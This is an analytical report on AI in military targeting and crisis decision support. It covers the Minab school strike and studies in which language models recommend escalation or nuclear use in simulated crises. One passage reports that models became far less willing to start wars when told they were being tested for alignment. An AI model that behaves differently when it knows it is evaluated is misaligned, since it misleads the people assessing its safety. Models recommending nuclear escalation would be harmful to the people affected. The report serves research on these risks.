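The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are also somewhat hard to reconcile. CNN's sources say commanders ignored alerts built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, while Bloomberg's officials say staff trusted software to raise such alerts. The two accounts may describe different people using different programs. The alerts may also have been too general to help. If the system marked hundreds of entries as old, the warning on the Minab entry would not have indicated that the site was a school.

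The environmental risk came from how the American systems were connected and from the pace of the operation. There are no reports that Iran disguised the school or tampered with American data. The target database was tightly coupled to Maven, which let the wrong entry move quickly towards a strike. The analyst's tool had no such link, so the correction did not reach them.

More time would have helped only if staff had used it to obtain new evidence. They had reviewed the building over several years, without the pressure of an approaching war, and had not changed its entry. A slower campaign using the same record might still have hit the school a week later, though perhaps when it was empty.

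It is also unclear whether a full civilian-protection team would have caught the mistake. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon official who assessed civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts had stopped his office's work on updating the lists of protected sites, but that those lists were already known to be out of date. A team that mapped civilian life around each target might still have found the school in a business directory.

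### Kunduz and Kabul

American forces had made similar mistakes without a system like Maven. On 3 October 2015, a gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed at least 42 people. General John Campbell, then the American commander there, said the crew had taken off early without the list of protected sites. Their targeting equipment pointed to an open field, so they looked for a building that matched a description of the intended target and chose the hospital. They sent its coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing. Headquarters had the list, but nobody noticed the coordinates were on it.

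On 29 August 2021, a drone crew in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing an attack for Islamic State. They then fired a missile that killed ten civilians, including seven children and the driver, who worked for an aid organisation. An Air Force inquiry blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. Crootof also sees confirmation bias in both strikes, because the operators read ambiguous information as evidence of a lawful target.

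| Strike | Mistaken belief | Information that could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| Kunduz, 2015 | A hospital was a building held by the Taliban | The list of protected sites at headquarters |
| Kabul, 2021 | An aid worker's car was part of a planned attack | Video that showed a child shortly before the strike |
| Minab, 2026 | A school was part of a naval base | The analyst's note, recent images and public listings |

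In all three cases, someone on the American side had the information needed to stop the attack, but it did not reach or persuade the people who could have stopped it. The comparison shows that a modern military can mistake a school or hospital for a target without AI, but it doesn't show that AI made no difference in Minab. Crews in Kunduz and Kabul misread what they were watching, whereas the planners of the Minab strike relied on an old file. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a closer match because its planners also relied on outdated databases.

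In Kunduz and Kabul the crews were concentrating on one building or one car, while in Iran, Minab was one of more than 1,000 targets in a day. Suppose one record in every 1,000 wrongly describes a school or hospital as military. A force that strikes 100 targets would expect 0.1 such mistakes, and a force that strikes 1,000 would expect one. Faster software can therefore increase the number of people killed by mistake even if the records are no less accurate. If it also leads staff to assume that someone else has checked, the rate of mistakes will rise too.

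The public record isn't good enough to tell whether the rate rose in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told senators in May that 13,629 munitions had led to one active investigation of civilian casualties. The Intercept (2026) calls it a "fiction" that Minab was the only incident, and the UN mission also examined a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The number of investigations may be low only because the staff cuts left few people to look for such incidents.

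### What the Pentagon's inquiry would have to show

The inquiry has been nearly complete for months. A general from outside Centcom led it and submitted the findings in April, and in May Cooper said it was "coming to an end". An American official told Cohen that it was then delayed because the failures went back years and needed further examination. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the findings until after the 3 November elections. More than 70 Democratic members of Congress had just demanded answers about civilian deaths in Iran, according to 24sata's *Pentagon nakon izbora sprema izviješće o napadu na školu u Iranu*.

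On 3 December, a month after the elections, the Pentagon had apparently still not published the report, although it had accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike in less than a month. It may also have collected less evidence than usual. Cohen's sources said that commanders had not ordered the final review that is standard after a notable strike, in which analysts examine all the relevant images and intelligence. The official who defended the delay told him that the inquiry was meant to replace that review.

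To settle the dispute, investigators would need Maven's logs, the history of the target's entry and the reviewers' accounts of what they looked at. A published report that only listed "over-reliance on AI" among the causes would not be enough. The next table shows what some possible findings would mean.

| Possible finding | What it would mean for AI's role |
|---|---|
| Planners chose the site before loading it into Maven | The software did not select the school, though it may have affected later checks |
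| Maven moved the site up into the first day's list | Its ranking contributed directly |
| An alert appeared on this entry and a commander dismissed it | The main failure was the commander's |
| No alert appeared, and training had led staff to expect one | The failure lay in how the military introduced and explained the software |
| Reviewers spent less time on targets because Maven had processed them | Over-reliance removed a real chance to catch the mistake |
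| Lists made without Maven contained as many outdated records | AI mainly affected how many targets the force could strike |

More than one of these could be true. Investigators could also run Palantir's new checking function on the Minab record as it stood on 27 February. If it flagged the school, that would support the experts who want more automation, although a fair test would also count how many valid targets it flagged. Investigators could not tell from the logs whether the administration would have ordered 1,000 strikes in a day without software that made so many possible, so they would have to question the officials who set the pace.

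## Do language models recommend escalation in simulated crises?

The Minab strike followed from an error about one building, but staffs can also ask a language model broader questions, such as how to respond when a rival's ships surround an aircraft carrier. Researchers use simulated crises to test how models answer these questions, because nobody can check the answers against a photograph and there have been too few real crises to use instead.

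In a typical study, researchers describe a crisis and tell the model to act as a country's leader or adviser. The model chooses from a list of actions that may range from opening talks to launching nuclear weapons. The researchers score each choice by severity. They repeat the test many times because the model's answers are partly random. A model escalates when it moves to a more severe kind of action, such as from threats to violence.

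### Eight invented countries

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five models in a game with eight invented countries. In each game, one model played all eight countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27. Another language model then described the consequences. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

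De-escalation scored −2, ordinary diplomacy 0, posturing 4, non-violent escalation 12, violence 28 and a nuclear strike 60. A country's daily score was the sum of its actions' scores. All five models escalated early, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the games. GPT-3.5 had the largest increase. In the neutral scenario, its average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, about two and a half times its starting value (the paper reports a 256 percent increase, but it is 156 percent). The other models' averages also rose, but most of those increases could have been due to chance.

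GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 launched nuclear weapons in about 0.2 percent of their actions, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. The fifth model, GPT-4-Base, had not received the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and about 7 percent of its actions were nuclear. It gave "We have it! Let's use it" as part of its justification for one attack.

A model with a lower average score can still be more violent. In games with the neutral start, Llama 2 had the lowest average, 4.4, although about one in 40 of its actions was violent. GPT-4 averaged 9.8 without any violence. Llama 2 took only about 240 actions per game, compared with about 760 for GPT-4, so a model that postured often could score higher than one that took fewer actions, some of them violent.

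### Models and human experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave people and language models the same simulated crisis, in which small Chinese militia vessels confront an American carrier group near Taiwan. The players advise the US president in two rounds, with 21 possible actions. The human players were 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated whole teams, in 80 games for each version of the instructions.

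GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did. The newer models matched the experts on fewer actions, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Not all of the differences were towards escalation. All three models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to recommend using a new AI weapon for targeting.

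The models were poor at imitating the people on a team. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change their choices. The simulated players also rarely disagreed, even when instructed to discuss the problem until they reached agreement. A commander who used such a model to preview a debate among advisers would therefore miss most of the disagreement.

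### Does a model give the same advice twice?

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) found models' decisions in a military crisis could change when researchers reworded the prompt or ran the same prompt again. An officer would stop trusting an adviser who switched from recommending talks to recommending a nuclear threat when nothing had changed.

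Jensen and colleagues, from the Washington think tank CSIS and the defence contractor Scale AI, then ran a larger test. They put each of 9,514 prompts to eight newer models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. The figure was 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

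The 43 percent sounds worse than it is, because agreement across five runs is a strict test. A model that gave its most common answer 85 percent of the time would give it five times in a row only about 44 percent of the time (0.85⁵). But a staff that asks only once can't tell whether it has received the model's usual answer. Asking several times would often help, because 78 percent of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts that also produced a non-nuclear answer in another run.

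Consistent advice can still be dangerous. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

### Does the advice depend on the country?

Some of the same researchers published the Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark in 2025. Elbaum and Panter (2025) summarise its results in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. The benchmark tested seven models on 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, with different countries in the leading role. Llama 3.1 8B escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the models were most aggressive when they acted for the United States or the United Kingdom.

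The 2026 nuclear benchmark produced a different order of countries. On average, models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States, the lowest of the nine nuclear-armed countries. The two results can both be right. The United States has often used conventional force but seldom threatens nuclear attack, and the models may be reproducing that pattern. The studies also tested different models, which may explain some of the difference.

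Jensen and colleagues don't call these differences bias, because countries have different nuclear policies. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Of the answers they reviewed with China in the leading role, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

The differences could still mislead a staff that uses a model to play its opponent. If American planners ask a model what North Korea will do, they may get a reasonable forecast based on the country's record, or an exaggerated version of its reputation. The benchmark cannot distinguish the two because it has no correct answers.

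### Games in which escalation pays

The highest rates of nuclear use come from games that reward it. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither side saw the other's choice until both had committed.

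In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. After a nuclear move, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

GPT-5.2 seemed to play very differently under deadlines. It lost all its games against the other models when there was no time limit but won 75 percent of those with one. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war, the median of its highest moves rose from 175 to 900 with deadlines. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

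All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear move, and a rule simulating accidents raised it to all-out war. Some of the paper's footnotes wrongly describe all-out war as GPT-5.2's choice.

The rules of Payne's game help explain these results. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead ended the game. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but a model that conceded would normally lose ground. The results are worrying because they show that these models will use nuclear weapons to win a game that rewards escalation, but they can't show that the models would do so where restraint is rewarded.

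Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made the incentive even stronger. A model advises the only nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game. A launch guarantees victory, and the opponent can't retaliate. Touchent told the model that the leadership expects to win but didn't mention civilians. He tested nine models in three situations and four languages, with 30 runs of each combination.

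Five of the models launched in at least 68 percent of runs under every condition, even when they were already certain to win. The other models' launch rates depended more on the condition. With English prompts, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90 percent of runs when its side was losing, but never when its side was level or ahead.

### Which findings persist in newer models?

The studies cover models released over about three years, but their results are hard to compare because the tests differ so much.

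| Study | Models | What a nuclear strike achieves in the test | How often models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | Five, from 2023 or earlier | Changes the countries' military and political ratings | 0 to 0.2% of actions; about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 | Nothing, since each question stands alone | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne | Three, including GPT-5.2 | Gains territory if the opponent escalates less | Tactical use in 95% of games |
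| Touchent | Nine, including GPT-5.2 | Certain victory | 0 to 100% of runs, depending on the model and situation |

Part of the gap between the second and third rows comes from their different units. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns with two players, so the models had roughly 31 chances per game to use nuclear weapons. If each choice independently carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, almost half the games would include it. At 9 percent, about 95 percent of games would. The choices weren't independent, since one strike can provoke another, but a modest rate per decision can still become a very high rate per game.

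Newer models, like older ones, therefore rarely use nuclear weapons in plain scenarios, but they threaten to use them more often than they do so. Models in the 2026 benchmark threatened nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent of their escalation answers. Results still differ widely between models, and they still depend on wording.

Better reasoning doesn't seem to solve the problem. Xu and colleagues (2025) obtained results similar to Rivera's with 12 later models, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026).

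Results for the newest models are less alarming. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a full-scale war. He varied five features of the decision, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims, and put each of the 32 combinations to each model ten times. Willingness averaged only about 21 out of 100, but for 17 of the 20 models the chance of success affected the answer more than any other feature, including the number of civilian victims.

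These models usually avoid starting a war when there is no crisis, but they escalate much more readily once a crisis has begun and they stand to gain something.

### Do the models treat it as a game?

Sceptics can object that a model may be writing fiction. Its training data includes thousands of thrillers and strategy-game reports, and it may launch missiles in a simulated crisis because that is what happens in such stories.

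Rivera and colleagues tried to avoid this by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and by not mentioning a simulation. In one variation, Lamparth and colleagues instead stressed that the players were only role-playing, which made no significant difference to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. But Touchent found that several models refused to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, yet answered when the same decision was a move in a board game.

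Models may also behave better in tests than in use. When Chupilkin repeated his experiment with one added sentence, "You are tested for alignment with human values", willingness to start a war fell in all 20 models, and the average dropped from about 21 to 7. Civilian deaths became the most important factor for 12 of the models, mainly because success and public support had less influence on their answers. The influence of civilian deaths itself did not rise much.

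Few real tests state their purpose so plainly, and Chupilkin did not preregister his analysis. But his result shows that a reassuring score may depend on telling the model what the test is for. Tests could therefore understate the risk as well as exaggerate it.

### Do the options push models towards force?

A fixed list of options can force a model into choices it would not otherwise make, because the list may leave out responses such as consulting allies or offering a conditional deal. To test this, Jensen and colleagues repeated a sample of their prompts with an added option, "None of the above", and let the models write their own proposals.

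Models used the option to propose their own answer in 12 of 64 escalation answers and 28 of 72 answers on other nuclear questions. Two reviewers compared these 40 proposals with the models' earlier choices. For 28 of the proposals, at least one reviewer judged that the proposal matched the model's usual answer. Of the other 12, eight moved towards restraint or cooperation and four towards more force. The original menu therefore made the models' choices slightly more forceful, but this effect was too small to explain most of them.

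Payne's menu offered eight kinds of concession that no model used, so a lack of peaceful options can't explain his results either. The rule that rewarded escalation with territory is a more likely cause.

### Do people do any better?

Human players escalate too. In the second round of Lamparth's game, the AI weapon has misfired and killed members of the Chinese militia. The table shows how likely each kind of team was to act aggressively at that point.

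| Players | After an aggressive first round | After a de-escalatory first round |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 94% | 65% |
| GPT-3.5 | 98% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 86% |

The experts were not peaceful, but they were more likely than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to stay restrained if they started that way. The difference between the experts and GPT-4 is small enough to be due to chance. Payne says this study found that models were "significantly more aggressive" than people, which overstates the results.

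Older research gives some reason to think machines escalate more than people. Rivera and colleagues cite a history by Emery, who found that heavily computerised wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use, perhaps because the programs left out the moral consequences. But neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues, who produced the most recent figures, had people play the same scenarios, so nobody knows how experts would have responded.

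None of these studies observed a real staff using a model's advice. Lamparth's experts and models played separately, and in most of the other games models responded only to one another. An officer might dismiss a suggested nuclear threat, or might treat it as a normal option because the model listed it. The experiments on deference described earlier show that either response is possible, but none of them tested written strategic advice during a crisis.

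### What causes the tendency?

Rivera and colleagues suggest the training text may partly explain the escalation. Scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they calm a crisis, and a model trained on their work may have picked up the same emphasis. Nobody has tested this directly. Doing so would require training similar models on different texts.

Touchent's experiment offers indirect support. In the situation where Claude Sonnet 4.6's side was already winning, he kept the prompt in English but told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93 percent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 percent when it reasoned in Japanese. Touchent thinks that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons may carry stronger associations with their victims, which would fit the result. However, he could not inspect the training data, and most of the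 models he tested showed no such effect.

Training after pretraining seems to make models less likely to escalate. The best evidence is that GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons in Rivera's games, while GPT-4-Base did so in about 7 percent of its actions. But GPT-4-Base also received a shorter history of the game and was worse at following instructions. Choosing randomly from the 27 actions would select each about 4 percent of the time, so some of its launches may have been random. Payne likewise suspects that training on human ratings made GPT-5.2 cautious until it faced a deadline, but he can't check this because he has no access to OpenAI's training records.

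The evidence about instructions is much stronger because researchers can change one sentence and keep everything else the same. Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at risk and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear threats and strikes rose by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7, but did not change significantly for the other five models.

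Instructions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. When Lamparth and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, it became more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. It may have followed that order and given more weight to protecting personnel than to avoiding escalation.

### How much can better instructions fix?

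Elbaum and Panter reran Rivera's neutral game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried changes that an officer without technical training could make. One lowered the "temperature", a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The others added fewer than 50 words to the instructions. Elbaum and Panter ran ten games for each change.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
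| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Advice drawn from research on escalation | under 1 point lower | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

These changes took little effort and had large effects. Telling the model about escalation had a much smaller effect than asking it to write down ways to avoid escalation before acting. No nuclear strikes occurred with the de-escalation instruction, though there were only about six in the ten original games. Escalation scores still rose during the games under every change.

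Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They call Mistral-7B a "hard test" because they expected a model with little safety training to escalate more. But its starting score of 6.37 was below the averages that Rivera and colleagues reported for GPT-4 (9.8) and GPT-3.5 (20.9) in the same scenario. If the two papers calculated their averages the same way, the test was easier than Elbaum and Panter expected, and the changes might work less well on a more aggressive model.

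They also did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would be rated very well for avoiding escalation. Elbaum and Panter accept that some escalation is justified and say the aim should be to match the model's advice to the user's needs. But a user who wants a reason to attack could presumably also get one by changing 50 words of the prompt.

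Lowering the temperature makes a model more likely to give its most probable answer. This helps when dangerous answers are rare, but if the most probable answer is a nuclear threat, a lower temperature will make the threat more frequent.

### From a test score to a real crisis

In the nuclear benchmark, which had 76 scenarios and five options, GLM-4.7 chose a nuclear threat or strike in 23 percent of its answers. That figure depends on which scenarios were included, so it can't be read as the chance that a government using GLM-4.7 would end up in a nuclear confrontation. If the benchmark had included another 76 scenarios about minor fishing disputes, and GLM-4.7 had never chosen a nuclear option in those, the figure for the same model would have been 11.5 percent.

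None of these studies measured how often staffs ask such questions, how often leaders follow the answers or how a rival would respond. Researchers would also need this information to estimate the chance of war. A military tool has its own instructions and documents, so it may behave differently than the underlying model does in a benchmark. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each such system separately.

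## How could failures in decision support lead to war between states?

Most military mistakes don't start wars. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan without hurting anyone. That November a missile exploded in Przewodów, a Polish village near Ukraine, during a heavy Russian bombardment of Ukrainian power stations. According to *Time to Act* (2023), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, people feared that Pakistan would retaliate for the first and that the second might draw NATO into war. Neither happened, and there is no public evidence that AI played a part in either accident.

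In both cases governments had time to investigate before deciding how to respond. Pakistan could examine the wreckage, and Poland and its allies could establish that the missile had probably come from Ukraine's own air defences. An error in a decision support system is more likely to lead to war when a government believes it must act before it can check the information.

### Crisis stability and the decision to strike

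A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) uses a broader term, strategic stability, for a balance of power that countries see as stable, so that none of them has to start or escalate a war it doesn't want. Governments can still choose war under these conditions, but fear alone shouldn't push them into it.

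Stability between nuclear powers depends largely on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can wait to see whether a warning is real, while one with a few missiles at known bases may feel that it has to launch them before they are destroyed.

An invented calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a government believes there is a probability p that an attack has begun. If the attack is real, waiting costs B more than striking at once. If there is no attack, striking costs C, because the government has started a war by mistake. The expected cost of waiting is pB and the expected cost of striking is (1 − p)C, so striking looks better when:

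p > C / (B + C)

If C is 9 and B is 1, the threshold is 0.9, so the government should wait unless it is at least 90 percent sure of an attack. If it comes to fear that an attack would destroy its forces, B might rise to 9, and the threshold would then fall to 0.5 even though the evidence of an attack is no stronger.

Decision support can affect all three quantities. A false warning raises p, and a report that the enemy has located the government's missiles raises B. A planning tool that forecasts a quick victory could lower C by making a mistaken strike seem less harmful. If C fell from 9 to 3 while B stayed at 1, the threshold would fall from 0.9 to 0.75.

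Each side's fear can also increase the other's. If one government knows that its rival feels vulnerable and might strike on weak evidence, it has more reason to expect an attack and to consider striking first. The economist Thomas Schelling described this problem during the Cold War.

### Three paths from a failure to a war

A CSET policy brief (Hoffman and Kim, 2023) describes how failures could lead to three kinds of escalation. Escalation is accidental when an unintended event sets it off, inadvertent when a government acts on purpose but misjudges the effect, and deliberate when a government chooses to escalate.

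Hoffman and Kim associate accidental escalation mainly with offensive operations that use AI or interfere with an adversary's AI. Suppose a state sends malicious code to blind a rival's regional air defences, and the code spreads through a shared data link to the rival's nuclear warning centre. Officers there see their screens go dark, as they might at the start of a nuclear attack. Their government puts its nuclear forces on alert, and the first state, which doesn't know how far its code has spread, sees the alert as a threat.

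A targeting error could have a similar effect. The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade caused a serious diplomatic crisis, but China had little reason to expect further American attacks, and the United States apologised. The same mistake during a standoff over Taiwan would be much harder to explain, especially if American officials didn't know why their software had recommended the building.

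Bad information can start inadvertent escalation, in which governments act deliberately but end up in a war that neither wanted. Suppose a rival holds an unannounced exercise, and a government's forecasting tool gives an 80 percent chance that the rival is preparing to invade. The government moves missiles towards the border as a warning. The rival thinks the missiles are there for an attack and mobilises, and the tool then gives an even higher chance of invasion.

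A partial precedent predates machine learning. In the early 1980s the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, used a computer model to help judge whether the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs of preparation, and some sent alarming reports that they didn't believe. No war followed, but the episode shows how a government that already fears an attack can collect evidence that seems to confirm its fear.

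A state can also misjudge an opponent when it attacks targets linked to nuclear weapons. A targeting tool might recommend striking a radar because it guides air defences, without recording that the radar also warns of nuclear attack. Daryl Kimball writes in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that India used autonomous weapons with AI-enabled targeting against nuclear-related infrastructure during its 2025 war with Pakistan, but he doesn't explain what AI contributed. If he is right, such attacks are possible and don't always lead to nuclear retaliation.

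A government could deliberately escalate if it discovered a compromise of the kind described earlier and no longer knew whether its missiles would launch or whether the enemy could see where they were. In the calculation above, this fear raises B and lowers the threshold for striking. Hoffman and Kim expect the pressure to be greatest when a conflict already appears imminent.

However, a government that distrusts its own systems may also doubt that a first strike would work. Suppose the compromise raises B from 1 to 9 but also doubles C to 18, because a failed strike would achieve nothing and bring retaliation. The threshold then falls only from 0.9 to about 0.67. If the compromise affected only the attacking forces, the threshold could rise. The same discovery could therefore make one government more likely to strike and another less likely.

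All these paths have several steps, and people can intervene at each step. If a failure must pass through four steps to cause a war, and each has a 20 percent chance, only about one failure in 625 would lead to war. In a severe crisis, every step becomes more likely. If each has an 80 percent chance, about 41 percent of failures would lead to war. The same error could therefore be far more dangerous during a mobilisation than in an ordinary week.

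Hoffman and Kim see a dilemma behind all three paths. Governments adopt AI to reduce uncertainty about the battlefield and their adversaries, but then they can't be sure when the AI itself will fail.

### Less time, unclear signals and pressure to deploy

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, or perhaps ten to fifteen minutes if launched from a submarine near the coast. AI can speed up a conventional war, though it doesn't change these flight times. Horowitz describes the fear that a country could lose such a war so quickly that its leaders would have no time for a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Leaders who fear this might plan to launch as soon as they receive a warning, or authorize lower commanders in advance to launch, and either choice would make a false alarm more dangerous.

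Experts in a US–China dialogue warned in September 2026 that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government could have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The affected government might not be able to tell whether its rival had ordered the interference or lost control of the AI system.

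AI may also make it harder for governments to read each other's signals. In a crisis, a government might move a few ships to show resolve while holding back its bombers to show restraint. This works only if the other side notices both. Payne summarises James Johnson's argument that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine such signals. A warning system might count the ships as a threat but ignore the bombers that stayed at home, because nobody trained it to treat keeping aircraft on the ground as a signal.

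Competition could lead states to deploy systems too early. Suppose two rivals each have a warning tool that needs another year of testing. Both would be safer if both waited, but each fears being slower in a crisis if it waits alone. So both deploy their tools now, with faults that the extra year might have exposed.

Horowitz thinks the danger is greatest when armed forces are enthusiastic enough about an algorithm to deploy it before researchers have made it reliable. If progress were faster, the algorithm might be reliable by the time it entered service, while much slower progress might lead armed forces to realise that it wasn't ready. It is therefore hard to say whether faster AI progress would increase or reduce the risk of war.

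### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile launch. Data from a simulated attack had entered the live warning system. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not aboard. Officers compared the display with data directly from satellites and radars, found no missiles and concluded within minutes that the alarm was false.

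The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system called Oko reported one American missile launch and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, reported this to his superiors as a malfunction rather than an attack. He later said that he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Investigators found that sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warnings.

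The NORAD officers and Petrov had different grounds for doubting the warnings. The officers had independent evidence that was unaffected by the simulation. Petrov had little to check the satellites against in the first minutes, so he relied on his general knowledge of how a war might begin.

Horowitz writes that nuclear war "could have easily resulted" if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be too strong, because his superiors would still have had to believe the report and order a launch, and Soviet radars would have shown nothing. But passing the alarm upwards would still have been dangerous, because Soviet leaders already feared a surprise attack.

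Another invented example shows why context and independent evidence both matter. Suppose a warning system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one in every 1,000 days without an attack. The chance of an attack is one in a million on an ordinary day and one in 200 on a day of severe crisis. A second, independent sensor is equally accurate. The table shows the chance that a reported attack is real and what a government would do if it followed the thresholds calculated earlier.

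| Evidence | Chance the attack is real | Threshold 0.9 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on an ordinary day | 0.1% | Wait | Wait |
| Alarm in a crisis | 83% | Wait | Strike |
| Alarm in a crisis, but the second sensor shows nothing | 5% | Wait | Wait |
| Alarm in a crisis from an improved system with one-tenth as many false alarms | 98% | Strike | Strike |
| Improved system's alarm, but the second sensor shows nothing | 33% | Wait | Wait |

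The improved system produces fewer false alarms, but people have more reason to believe each one. This is clearly safer for a government with vulnerable forces, which would have acted on the old system's alarms anyway and now receives a tenth as many false ones. A government with secure forces would have waited after an alarm from the old system but might strike after one from the new. The second sensor prevents a mistaken strike in both cases, as long as somebody sees its result. If software combined the two sensors into a single score, the officer on watch might never learn that they disagreed.

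It is hard to guess what a machine-learning system would have done in Petrov's place. It might have dismissed five missiles as an error, as he did, if its developers had trained it only on simulations of massive attacks, but it might have rated the alarm as credible if they had trained it to recognise any launch. To include the reflections from the clouds in the training data, the developers would also have had to foresee them, which Oko's designers did not.

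Horowitz points out that every developer of such a system faces this problem, because there are no recordings of nuclear attacks to learn from. Developers have to simulate the attacks, so the system learns their assumptions about how an attack would begin.

### How much AI is in nuclear warning and command?

Launch authority, the power to order the use of nuclear weapons, is only a small part of nuclear operations, which also depend on satellites, radars, communications and the staff who interpret the data. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's first leader, stressed this difference in a September 2026 speech published as *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration* (2026). He thinks the most serious risks may come from AI that shapes what commanders believe and how fast they decide, even if it never has authority over a weapon.

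Horowitz lists the United States, Britain, France and China among the governments that say they will not integrate AI into key nuclear decisions. In 2022 the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But, as with targeting, that person may see only the information that software has selected.

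Russia is the main source of concern about automated launch because the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. It was meant to pass launch authority to lower-ranking officers if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the leadership. Accounts differ on how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Most say a person still made the launch decision, so the system was not fully automatic. It did not use machine learning.

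There is more evidence of AI in missile warning than in launch. Agahi (2026) reports in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that existing American warning systems are partly automated and that people still interpret what they detect. She also reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. By September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. Neither the development work nor the announcement shows that the software is in service.

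The United States also plans to connect nuclear command with its wider military networks. Fujimoto and Benz note that this is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's strategy for a joint command network, which uses AI to organise incoming information. The connection could give nuclear commanders a fuller picture of a conventional war, but it could also pass on errors in the information from that war.

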